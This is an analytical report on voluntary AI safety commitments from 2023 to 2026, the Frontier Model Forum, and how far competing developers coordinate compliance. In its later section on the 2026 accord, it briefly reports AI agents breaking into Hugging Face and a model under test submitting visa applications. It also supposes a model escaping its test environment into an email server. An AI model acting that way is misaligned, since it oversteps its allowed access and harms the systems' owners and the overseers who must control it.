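# Voluntary AI commitments to governments and the coordination of compliance through industry forums

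## Voluntary commitments, industry forums and what counts as coordination

Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) have made a series of written promises to governments about how they will test, secure and oversee those models. No law required them to make these promises or requires them to keep them. Several frontier developers also fund and govern a non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), where they work together on safety problems. Do competitors that make the same promise to a government, and discuss it in a shared body, decide together how to keep it?

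Whether companies coordinated affects what an outsider can learn from their behaviour. Suppose six companies adopt the same kind of safety test. If each company chose it independently, six teams have judged the test good enough, which is some evidence that it is. If they agreed on it in a meeting, the choice may reflect only one judgement. A joint decision can lead a careless company to do more, but it can also let a careful one do less, and it is not obvious in advance which will happen.

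### What a voluntary commitment is

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government without being legally required to make or keep it. A company that falls short risks its reputation and the government's goodwill, but the commitment itself provides for no fine. A safety policy that a company publishes on its own initiative is not a voluntary commitment in this sense, because the company has promised nothing to a government. But companies can also promise governments that they will publish such policies, as they did in Seoul in 2024.

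Governments have collected commitments from AI companies in four main rounds.

| Date | Round | Signatories on the day | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House, first round | 7 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 12 September 2023 | White House, second round | 8 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 21 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and the UK | 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
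| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 6 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) |

Apple joined the 2023 commitments in July 2024, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported, bringing the total to 16 signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had signed up to the Seoul text by February 2025. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were original signatories each time, counting the two White House rounds of 2023 as one.

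The most obvious reason for a government to seek voluntary commitments instead of legislation is speed. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the first seven companies were taking on their commitments "immediately", while officials were still drafting an executive order and only intended to pursue legislation. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". The executive order followed in October 2023. President Trump later rescinded it, but nobody undid the commitments, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

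Governments also did not know what rule to write. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which companies signed in 2023, acknowledges that evaluating models was still "an open area of scientific inquiry", including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. A statute would have had to prescribe a method that nobody could yet specify, whereas a voluntary commitment lets companies try several. Wang and colleagues count this among the advantages of voluntary measures, along with the chance to harmonise practice across different legal systems. The second advantage mattered greatly in Seoul. The 16 companies named in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and no single legislature could easily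 have bound them all. In *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the law firm Freshfields thought it particularly significant that Chinese and American companies had signed the same text, given how differently their governments regulate technology.

The 2026 accord rests on different reasoning. On the day he signed it, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord does allow that it may "over time" make sense to turn its steps into law. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of AI safety failures. That reading fits the president's remarks better than the idea of a bridge to regulation does.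 The difference matters for coordination because a company that expects regulation soon also expects an official to tell it what compliance means. Without that prospect, the companies and any body they share largely decide what the promise means.

Companies sometimes sign because the commitment requires little change from them. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories of the 2026 accord were already taking some of its steps in some form, or had promised them before. In Seoul, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs welcomed the commitments as a way to spread practices like the framework OpenAI had adopted the year before. Companies also want the public to trust them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House in 2026 that "safety is how trust is earned", and according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the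 need for public confidence that the technology works as intended.

Early signatories also gain influence over the text. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical comparison of AI governance arrangements, objects that the laboratories design the commitments, define the risks covered, choose the evaluation criteria and later revise the terms on their own. The objection is hard to dismiss for the 2026 accord, because a signatory drafted it.

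Competition is a further motive. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a study of American antitrust law, Felstead (2025) describes the pressure on developers as a race in which they may neglect safety to release the next product. Felstead calls this a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all took care, but each believes it gains by taking less care than the rest. When every rival makes the same promise on the same day, each has some assurance that the others will bear the same costs. That assurance depends on believing that the others will keep their word, so signatories have an honest reason to keep talking to each other after they sign. They also have a less honest reason, which is that none of them stands out as the laggard if they all read the promise narrowly. Both motives lead to the same meetings, so observers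 can infer little from the fact that companies meet.

### What an industry forum is

An industry forum is a standing body that competing companies fund and govern to work on shared problems. The Frontier Model Forum fits this definition closely, since its member companies pay its fees and their representatives make up its board. Its stated tasks are to identify best practices, advance the science of AI safety and security, and help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month all four signed the first White House commitments. Those commitments included a promise to establish or join a forum for developing and adopting shared standards. The government had therefore asked for some joint work, so the existence of such work is no sign of impropriety.

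The law gives a regulator power over every company in its field, backed by penalties, whereas an industry forum has authority only over its members, and only as much as they grant it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* maintains that no institution can compel a frontier laboratory to change, delay or withdraw a model, and that "no forum exists before which labs must justify safety decisions". "Forum" here means a body that can demand an answer, which the Frontier Model Forum does not claim to be.

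A forum is harder to distinguish from a standards body. A standards body follows a set procedure to publish technical specifications that anyone may adopt. The procedure is usually open to users, officials and academics as well as producers. The American National Standards Institute, which oversees the US voluntary standards system, noted in *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) that the first White House round included a pledge to work with "standards-setting bodies and industry peers". The Forum belongs with the industry peers. It undertakes to support the development of standards, and only its members' representatives sit on the board that oversees this work.

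Finally, a lobbying group tries to change what a government does. The Forum has the tax status of an American business association, which would permit lobbying, but it says that it does none. Its public role in Seoul concerned implementation. In the UK government's announcement, its executive director, Chris Meserole, said that the Forum looked forward to working with industry, government and scientists to "turn the commitments into practice". That work falls between making a commitment and acting on it, and if companies coordinate their compliance through a forum at all, they would do so at this stage.

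### Five degrees of coordination

Coordination of compliance means that companies decide together what counts as keeping a promise, or when and how to keep it, instead of each deciding alone. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, defines the broader term "industry self-regulation" as a scenario in which the participants set the standards and enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. Its reference cases include the Forum, the 2023 White House commitments and the scaling policies of individual companies. This grouping suits the paper's aim of comparing industry with other possible overseers, but it doesn't separate a policy that one company wrote alone from work that several companies do jointly.

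A finer scale asks how much of its own decision each company has given up:

1. Responding alike to the same demand, which is not coordination. Example: companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before a summit in early 2025 all publish shortly before it.
2. Exchanging information. Example: the Forum's members share information under an agreement that the Forum announced in March 2025.
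3. Agreeing on what a promise means. Example (invented): members decide that a tester whom the company pays still counts as independent.
4. Agreeing on a minimum or a date. Example: in December 2026 the six signatories of the White House accord agree to hire external auditors by the end of the month.
5. Monitoring and penalising one another. Example (invented): members inspect each other's safety tests and expel a company that skips them.

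Later sections use these degrees to state how far a given piece of evidence reaches.

Degree one, parallel conduct, needs the most care because from outside it can look just like the other degrees. Companies act alike without having agreed to do so. Often an outside factor, such as a shared deadline, moves them all at once. A company may also copy a rival's published framework without any agreement between them. A striking pattern may have several explanations. When Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public record of keeping the 2023 commitments, the six members of the Forum took the top six places. Membership may have helped them, but they were also among the earliest signatories, and companies that already took safety more seriously may have been more likely to join. Two of the study's thirty indicators also concern a forum or mechanism for sharing information, so membership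 itself may have added to the score.

Exchanging information (degree two) leaves every company free to decide, but it makes matching easier, since a company that knows its rivals' plans can follow them without asking. Felstead observes that very few details are public about how the Forum's members share information, which limits what outsiders can infer from the 2025 agreement. He also lists forms of cooperation that companies can arrange directly, including testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. Such testing resembles monitoring, but it remains an exchange of information without an agreed rule to test against or a penalty for failing.

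The promises are worded loosely enough to leave signatories plenty of room to agree on what they mean (degree three). Wang and colleagues found the 2023 text so often vague that they had to break its eight commitments into those thirty indicators before they could score any company. Every signatory must also interpret the text, and it can do so alone, with its competitors or with a government's help. The published result may look much the same in each case.

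The December 2026 dates show how degree four can shade into degree one. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, the six companies agreed on the milestones at a meeting with officials of the administration's AI task force. Because the companies accepted the dates jointly, this is agreement on a date, with a government as a party to it. If the White House had simply announced a date and each company had met it, that would have been parallel conduct with a common cause. The agreement also requires less than it may appear to. The companies undertook to have "minimum internal standards" for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, but the reported wording does not commit them all to the same minimum. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire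 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Felstead describes a much more demanding agreement of the same degree, in which developers would all pause if a model crossed certain safety thresholds.

When parties agree to a minimum, each has a reason to fall short while the others comply. Monitoring and penalties (degree five) would address this problem. Trump has said that the 2026 accord works this way, telling reporters that the companies are "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The same day he also praised the companies' "self-policing", which is closer to what the accord sets out. Under its steps, each company sets up its own controls, works with an outside auditor and has a committee of its own board review the findings. No reported term lets one signatory inspect or punish another, so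 the claim that the accord reaches degree five currently rests on Trump's description alone.

Companies can coordinate to any of the five degrees without the Forum. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea of the accord to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before the signing. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, adds that Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and that Huang helped to gather support among the guests. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but neither company signed, although Microsoft had helped to found the Forum and Amazon is a member. Nvidia and SpaceX signed, although neither was on Felstead's 2025 list of Forum members. The companies plainly made this promise together. Whether they are also working together to keep it is a separate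 question, and the Forum's membership list is a poor guide to which companies would take part.

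## What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 mix specific wording with wording that leaves the judgement to the company, often in the same sentence. If a company promises to publish a report, any outsider can check whether it has. If it promises to share details with its government "as appropriate", the company decides what is appropriate. Companies can agree among themselves on what a promise means only if its wording leaves the meaning open, as in the second example.

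### The eight White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the commitments that seven companies accepted in July 2023 under the headings "safety", "security" and "trust".

Under safety, companies first promise to red-team new models for every major public release, using their own staff and outside experts. They will give "significant attention" to five subjects: whether a model makes it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it helps with cyberattacks, what it can do when it uses tools or controls physical equipment, whether it can copy itself, and societal risks such as discrimination. Second, they promise to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, and to join or set up a forum.

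The third and fourth commitments concern security. Companies promise to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Only staff who need the weights for their jobs should have access, and the company should have a programme for detecting threats from insiders. Companies also promise to use bounties, contests or prizes to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.

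The remaining four commitments come under trust. The fifth is to develop watermarks or provenance data (a record of where content came from) so that people can recognise AI-generated audio and images. Text is apparently not covered, as the research organisation GovAI noted at the time in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The sixth is to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial test results. The seventh is to prioritise research on societal risks, and the eighth is to support AI projects on problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

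| Commitment | What an outsider can check | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Whether the company has published an account of its tests | Which releases are "major"; how much attention is "significant" |
| 2. Information sharing | Whether it belongs to a forum or similar body | What to share; which shared standards to adopt |
| 3. Security of weights | Very little from outside | What storage is "appropriately secure"; whose job requires access |
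| 4. Reports from outsiders | Whether a bounty, contest or prize exists | Which weaknesses qualify; how much to pay |
| 5. Marking AI content | Whether images and audio carry a mark; whether a detection tool exists | How "robust" the mark has to be |
| 6. Public reporting | Whether a report exists and covers the listed topics | Which releases are "significant"; which results are "responsible" to disclose |
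| 7. Research on societal risks | Whether the company has published any | How much research is enough; what "empowering" a safety team means |
| 8. Society's challenges | Whether it supports any such project | Almost everything else |

The third commitment is less vague than its row suggests. A company either has a programme for detecting insider threats or it doesn't, but only people inside the company can see which. Wang and colleagues point out that the sixth commitment is the only one under which companies promised to make information public. A company may therefore keep several of the others without giving outsiders any evidence that it has.

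The seventh commitment has the opposite problem, because almost any evidence can satisfy it. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child sexual exploitation, even though end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse material. Two members of the team first scored every company separately, and they disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgements. The team names ambiguous wording as a core source of this disagreement. Since researchers on the same project with no money at stake disagreed this often, honest disagreement between competing companies would not be surprising.

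### Which models the promises cover, and for how long

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. A company's commitments therefore depend on how powerful its rivals' models are. A developer could release its most powerful model yet without having committed to red-team it, if a competitor's model was still more powerful.

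When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the definition so that the commitments applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. This brought the third-place developer's new model into scope. Neither definition covered a smaller, cheaper model from the leading company, however many people used it.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the day of signing, the July text covers practically every major model that a signatory has released since, because nearly all of them surpass the 2023 version of GPT-4. If it refers to the day of release, the text covers only models that are more capable than any before them. It is also unclear whether the definition in the September document replaced the earlier one for the first seven companies. Wang and colleagues treat it as changing the scope and score each company on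 its flagship model, which is sensible, but a July signatory could defend a narrower reading.

Other changes in September gave companies more discretion. The new version recognises that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, and it requires red-teamers to cover the five subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". These changes made sense because the new signatories included companies that build few models of their own, and testing a design tool for its ability to help build radiological weapons would waste time. But the text leaves each company to decide which subjects are relevant.

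Neither version has an end date. Companies "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Paul Scharre, a director at the Washington think tank CNAS, argued in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments had to lead to binding rules. The condition for ending them has since become hard to apply. The text does not specify whose regulations count, whether a law can release a company from one commitment at a time, or who decides.

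According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, and other legal requirements. The framework covers cyber and weapons risks, the protection of model weights and the handling of safety incidents, so it overlaps with the first and third commitments. It does not appear to cover watermarks or climate research. One signatory could conclude that state law has already released it from part of the promise, while another could conclude that only a federal law would do so. Anthropic also maintains a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which it updated in February 2026 and still describes as voluntary.

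A company could also drop its commitments without announcing it. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its website, which a group called The Midas Project had noticed. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour them. Because the commitments contain no procedure for withdrawing, outsiders had only Clark's statement as evidence that they still applied.

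### The promise to join a forum

Under the second commitment, companies promise to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" to develop and adopt "shared standards and best practices" for frontier AI safety. The government kept this request for joint work in the September version.

The request could lead to coordination as high as degree four on the five-degree scale. The forum can pass on information about new capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, which is degree two. If its members developed a shared standard for red-teaming, they would be agreeing on what the first commitment means, which is degree three. If they all adopted the standard, it could work as an agreed minimum, which is degree four. The text does not provide for companies to inspect or penalise one another.

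Here, companies firmly promised only to establish or join a forum where they "can" develop shared standards. A company that joined one, attended its meetings and adopted no standards could fairly claim to have kept this part of the promise.

NIST, the US government's standards agency, wrote the only existing standard that the text names, the AI Risk Management Framework. If every signatory adopted this public document, their practices would converge without any negotiation among them. But the sentence that names it also mentions future standards for red-teaming, safety and societal risks, without saying who would write them. Companies that wanted to write them together could cite that sentence as an invitation.

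Companies could meet this part of the commitment by joining a forum other than the Frontier Model Forum. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies had met it by joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run body that NIST established. The researchers did not automatically credit Consortium members with sharing information about risks, because it was unclear whether they did so there. Seven companies earned credit for sharing such information, largely through their membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

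Three of the seven signatories, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, were not initially members of the Frontier Model Forum. GovAI noted their absence in July 2023 and suggested that they might share information in a more limited or ad hoc way. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

Under the fifth commitment, companies also promised to work with industry peers and standards-setting bodies on a technical framework for recognising AI-generated audio and images. Eight of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues studied build models that produce such content, and six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose published standards many of them follow. If two of these companies label an image in the same way, the joint standards work they promised to do can explain it without any private agreement.

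Neither version mentions competition law, which limits what rivals may agree with each other. The September version adds that the forum can help companies share information in line with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Both versions describe the commitments as consistent with existing laws, so it is hard to read the forum clause as an exemption from competition law.

### The Seoul commitments

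Seven of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 had not signed the 2023 White House commitments: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. By signing in Seoul, they promised much of what the others had already promised. Signatories of the Seoul text affirm that they will implement "current best practices", followed by a list that covers all eight subjects of the White House commitments.

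The Seoul commitments dropped most of the 2023 item on information sharing. They retain only a promise "to work toward information sharing", with no mention of a forum. A company that works with its rivals on the Seoul commitments therefore cannot cite a forum clause in them, although it can cite the 2023 clause if it also signed those commitments. Signatories at Seoul also promise to "contribute to and take into account" emerging best practice and international standards, but taking a standard into account requires less than adopting it.

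The main new promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise is the easiest to check in either text because it names a document and a deadline. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The rest of the text published by the UK government describes three outcomes in eight numbered paragraphs. Five of these cover the first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage risks. Companies promise to assess the risks of a model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they chose them, with specific examples. They will describe the safeguards that keep risks below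 the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. They will also keep investing in their ability to do all this.

An outsider with a copy of the framework can check whether it includes the thresholds, the explanation and the examples. The text also provides that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which ought to rule out a vague threshold such as "unacceptable danger". But the company decides which risks are severe, what mitigation is adequate, where the threshold lies and whether a given model has crossed it. It is meant to take input from "trusted actors", including its home government, though again only as appropriate.

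The second outcome is accountability. Companies promise to keep reviewing their internal governance and to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to carry out the first five paragraphs. A framework can name the responsible committee, but it is much harder to see whether that committee has enough staff, or enough authority to stop a launch.

Under the third outcome, transparency, companies promise to publish how they are implementing the commitments. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgment itself, and outsiders cannot check it without seeing the withheld information. Companies also promise to explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders in assessing risks and in checking that they follow their own frameworks, so a company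 that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so.

The definition of frontier AI is broader than the one the White House used in July 2023, because it covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Even so, a company whose best model is some way behind could argue that it has no frontier model to which it can apply the framework it promised to publish. The commitments contain no clause under which they lapse. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly.

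On 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, the UK government added Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai to the list, bringing the total to 20 (MLex, 2025). The text sets no separate deadline for companies that joined late, so it is unclear whether these four had to produce a framework within days or had no deadline at all.

### The G7 code of conduct

In 2023 the G7 governments published a third text, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, whose eleven actions largely overlap with the commitments in the other two. The G7 presents it as voluntary guidance, and companies have not signed it in the way they signed the others. Its fourth action includes a clause similar to the White House's forum clause, under which organisations should "establish or join mechanisms" to develop and adopt shared standards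 "where appropriate".

Unlike the other two, the code has a standing reporting scheme. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, launched it in February 2025 at the G7's request, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports from the first round. A revised version followed in May 2026, with tick-box answers that make reports easier to compare, and organisations had submitted another 31 by September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Organisations write their own reports, so the reports show what a company claims to do. Many participants are also far from the frontier of AI development. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the list, but Anthropic, Google and Meta were not.

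### How two companies can both comply

When the Seoul commitments came out, the UK government announced that companies had agreed not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". Under the commitments, each company measures the risk against thresholds it sets itself, although readers of the announcement could easily have assumed a common limit.

Two companies could respond differently to the same test results and both truthfully claim to have kept the commitment not to deploy. For example, both might run the same tests on equally capable models and find that the models can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen but cannot help anyone design a new one. If the first company's framework set the threshold at substantial help to a student, the company would hold its model back for three months while it built safeguards. If the second company's framework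 set the threshold at the design of new pathogens, the company would release its model that week with no extra safeguards. Both companies would have published a threshold, explained it, given examples, tested the model and kept the risk below the threshold.

Companies can also interpret the commitments differently after a model crosses a threshold. They may continue developing and deploying it only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, so each company makes that judgment itself. If the first company decided that a simple filter on users' questions was enough, it could have released its model in the same week as its rival.

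Both companies have reasons to want this gap closed. The first has lost three months of sales to a competitor that made the same promise. It would gain if the second company lowered its threshold to match, and also, in a narrower sense, if an agreement let it raise its own. The second company may worry that journalists will compare the two frameworks. A forum gives the companies a place to discuss where the threshold should be. They could also decide part of what the promise means by agreeing on something more modest, such as what counts as substantial help or which test measures it, while each company sets its own threshold.

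Other bodies could do the same work, most obviously governments, since the companies made the promise to them and agreed to take their input on thresholds. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union declared that they intended to help define thresholds. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the British minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in July 2025 that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that its AI Security Institute was continuing to discuss with the major developers how to implement their frameworks.

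## The White House accord of September 2026 and its deadlines

The 2026 accord followed several incidents that had alarmed the public and embarrassed the industry. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the attack "ignited the latest safety push". Several AI executives called for slower development, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei the most vocal. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day, President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, met the executives over lunch at the White House, and six companies signed a one-page accord whose reported text does not mention slowing development.

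News reports give the accord two titles, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord concerns the models that companies are building now.

### How the companies drafted it

Gold first reported that the accord grew out of a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's account, in which five people familiar with the White House meeting described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of them said that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text before the lunch. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg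 credited the leaders as a group, telling reporters that they had drafted a list of principles, according to Scribner and colleagues.

Competitors therefore had direct contact over the wording of a promise they were all about to make. People with knowledge of that contact described it to two news organisations, which is better evidence than outsiders usually get. The drafting also affects how companies keep the promise, because whoever writes it can leave its hardest terms undefined. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell which company asked for which phrase, or what the officials changed.

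Stan describes contacts between chief executives, Johnson and the administration, none of which involved the Frontier Model Forum. This is only weak evidence that the Forum had no role, since people who knew about the lunch might not have known what the companies' policy staff were discussing elsewhere. Still, the chief executives were about to have lunch with the president and had little need for an industry body to help them agree on a one-page text.

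Trump and six technology executives signed the accord personally, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to", although Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

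### Four layers of controls and audits

The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then promises four "layers" of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of areas to watch. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
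- **An internal team.** The company gives a team the power to make sure that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

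If a model in training escapes its test environment and gets into the company's email server, the first layer's software, which logs the model's network connections, should raise an alarm. If it does not, the internal team should discover that the logging missed part of the system and have the logging repaired. The auditor should later test the repair, and the directors should read about the whole episode and ask why it happened. The clause about hacking was probably written with the Hugging Face attack in mind.

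The phrase "as intended" weakens the accord because each company decides what it intends its controls to do. An auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as intended. The reported text doesn't specify how good the controls must be or how much risk is too much. Under the accord, companies agree only to remedy problems, whereas in Seoul they promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, in extreme cases, to hold a model back.

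In other respects the accord demands more than the Seoul commitments. A company could satisfy Seoul's provision on outside scrutiny by explaining that it used none, whereas the accord's signatories have promised to bring in an auditor. Seoul's signatories promised to assess risks during training only "as appropriate", while the accord covers training without that qualification. The accord also involves the directors, who, unlike a safety team, can overrule a chief executive.

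### The promise to keep meeting

According to webindia123, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. This commitment has attracted less notice than the four layers, but it matters more for coordination.

This clause goes further than the forum clause of 2023, which companies could satisfy by joining a government-run consortium. Under the accord, the six signatories have told the government that they will write standards together themselves. Agreeing on what counts as a sound internal control would be degree three on the five-degree scale, and adopting the result as a common minimum would be degree four. ANI paraphrases the clause instead of quoting it, so it is hard to know how firm the commitment is.

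As reported, the clause sets no place or timetable for the meetings and does not provide for published minutes or for the participation of officials or independent experts. The Forum could host the meetings, but it would be an awkward fit because its membership overlaps only partly with the accord's signatories. Competition law applies to what the companies agree, wherever they meet.

The six companies announced in advance that they would work on standards together, so if they publish very similar standards next year, the similarity will reveal little that wasn't already public. It would be more useful to know what they considered and rejected, such as a stricter test that one company proposed and the others refused.

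### The task force and the December dates

On the day of the signing, Trump said that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", Rugaber and colleagues reported. In early October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the committee, called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Trump promised that the force would reach out to a wide range of groups, including AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

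The task force had its first case within days. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The incident prompted the task force's first "action" (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force formally adopted its charter mid-month (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December, Clayton's task force met representatives of the six companies to agree on deadlines. Three vice chairs, Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, took part, as did Michael Kratsios, the president's chief adviser on science and technology policy. The White House published the outcome that evening on one of its social media accounts. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists five steps. The wording that The Jerusalem Post quotes from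 the White House statement shows that some are firmer than others.

| Deadline | What each company undertakes | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | "Committed" |
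| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

Some reports presented the last item as an obligation. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) states that the committees must hold their first meeting by the end of January. The White House's wording makes that date only a target, so a company whose committee first meets in March would not have broken its commitment.

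The order of the steps is also odd. Each company will hire its auditor a month before its standards are due. The board committee is meant to review compliance by the day the standards are due, but the auditor has no deadline to finish, so the directors may have no audit to read. The early hiring may be meant to let the auditor tell a company that its draft standards are too weak, but an auditor that has helped write a standard is less independent when it later judges the company against it.

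The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. Under the December statement, companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuous observation of the models. Checking controls requires records and interviews with staff, while monitoring models requires access to them, probably for months. A company could hire either kind of auditor by 31 December and claim to have done what it agreed.

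Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That judgement is fair but limited. A company could have put off an undated promise indefinitely without breaking it, but now outsiders can see if it misses a deadline. The dates will also help outsiders test whether companies are coordinating, although companies might act at the same time simply because they share a deadline.

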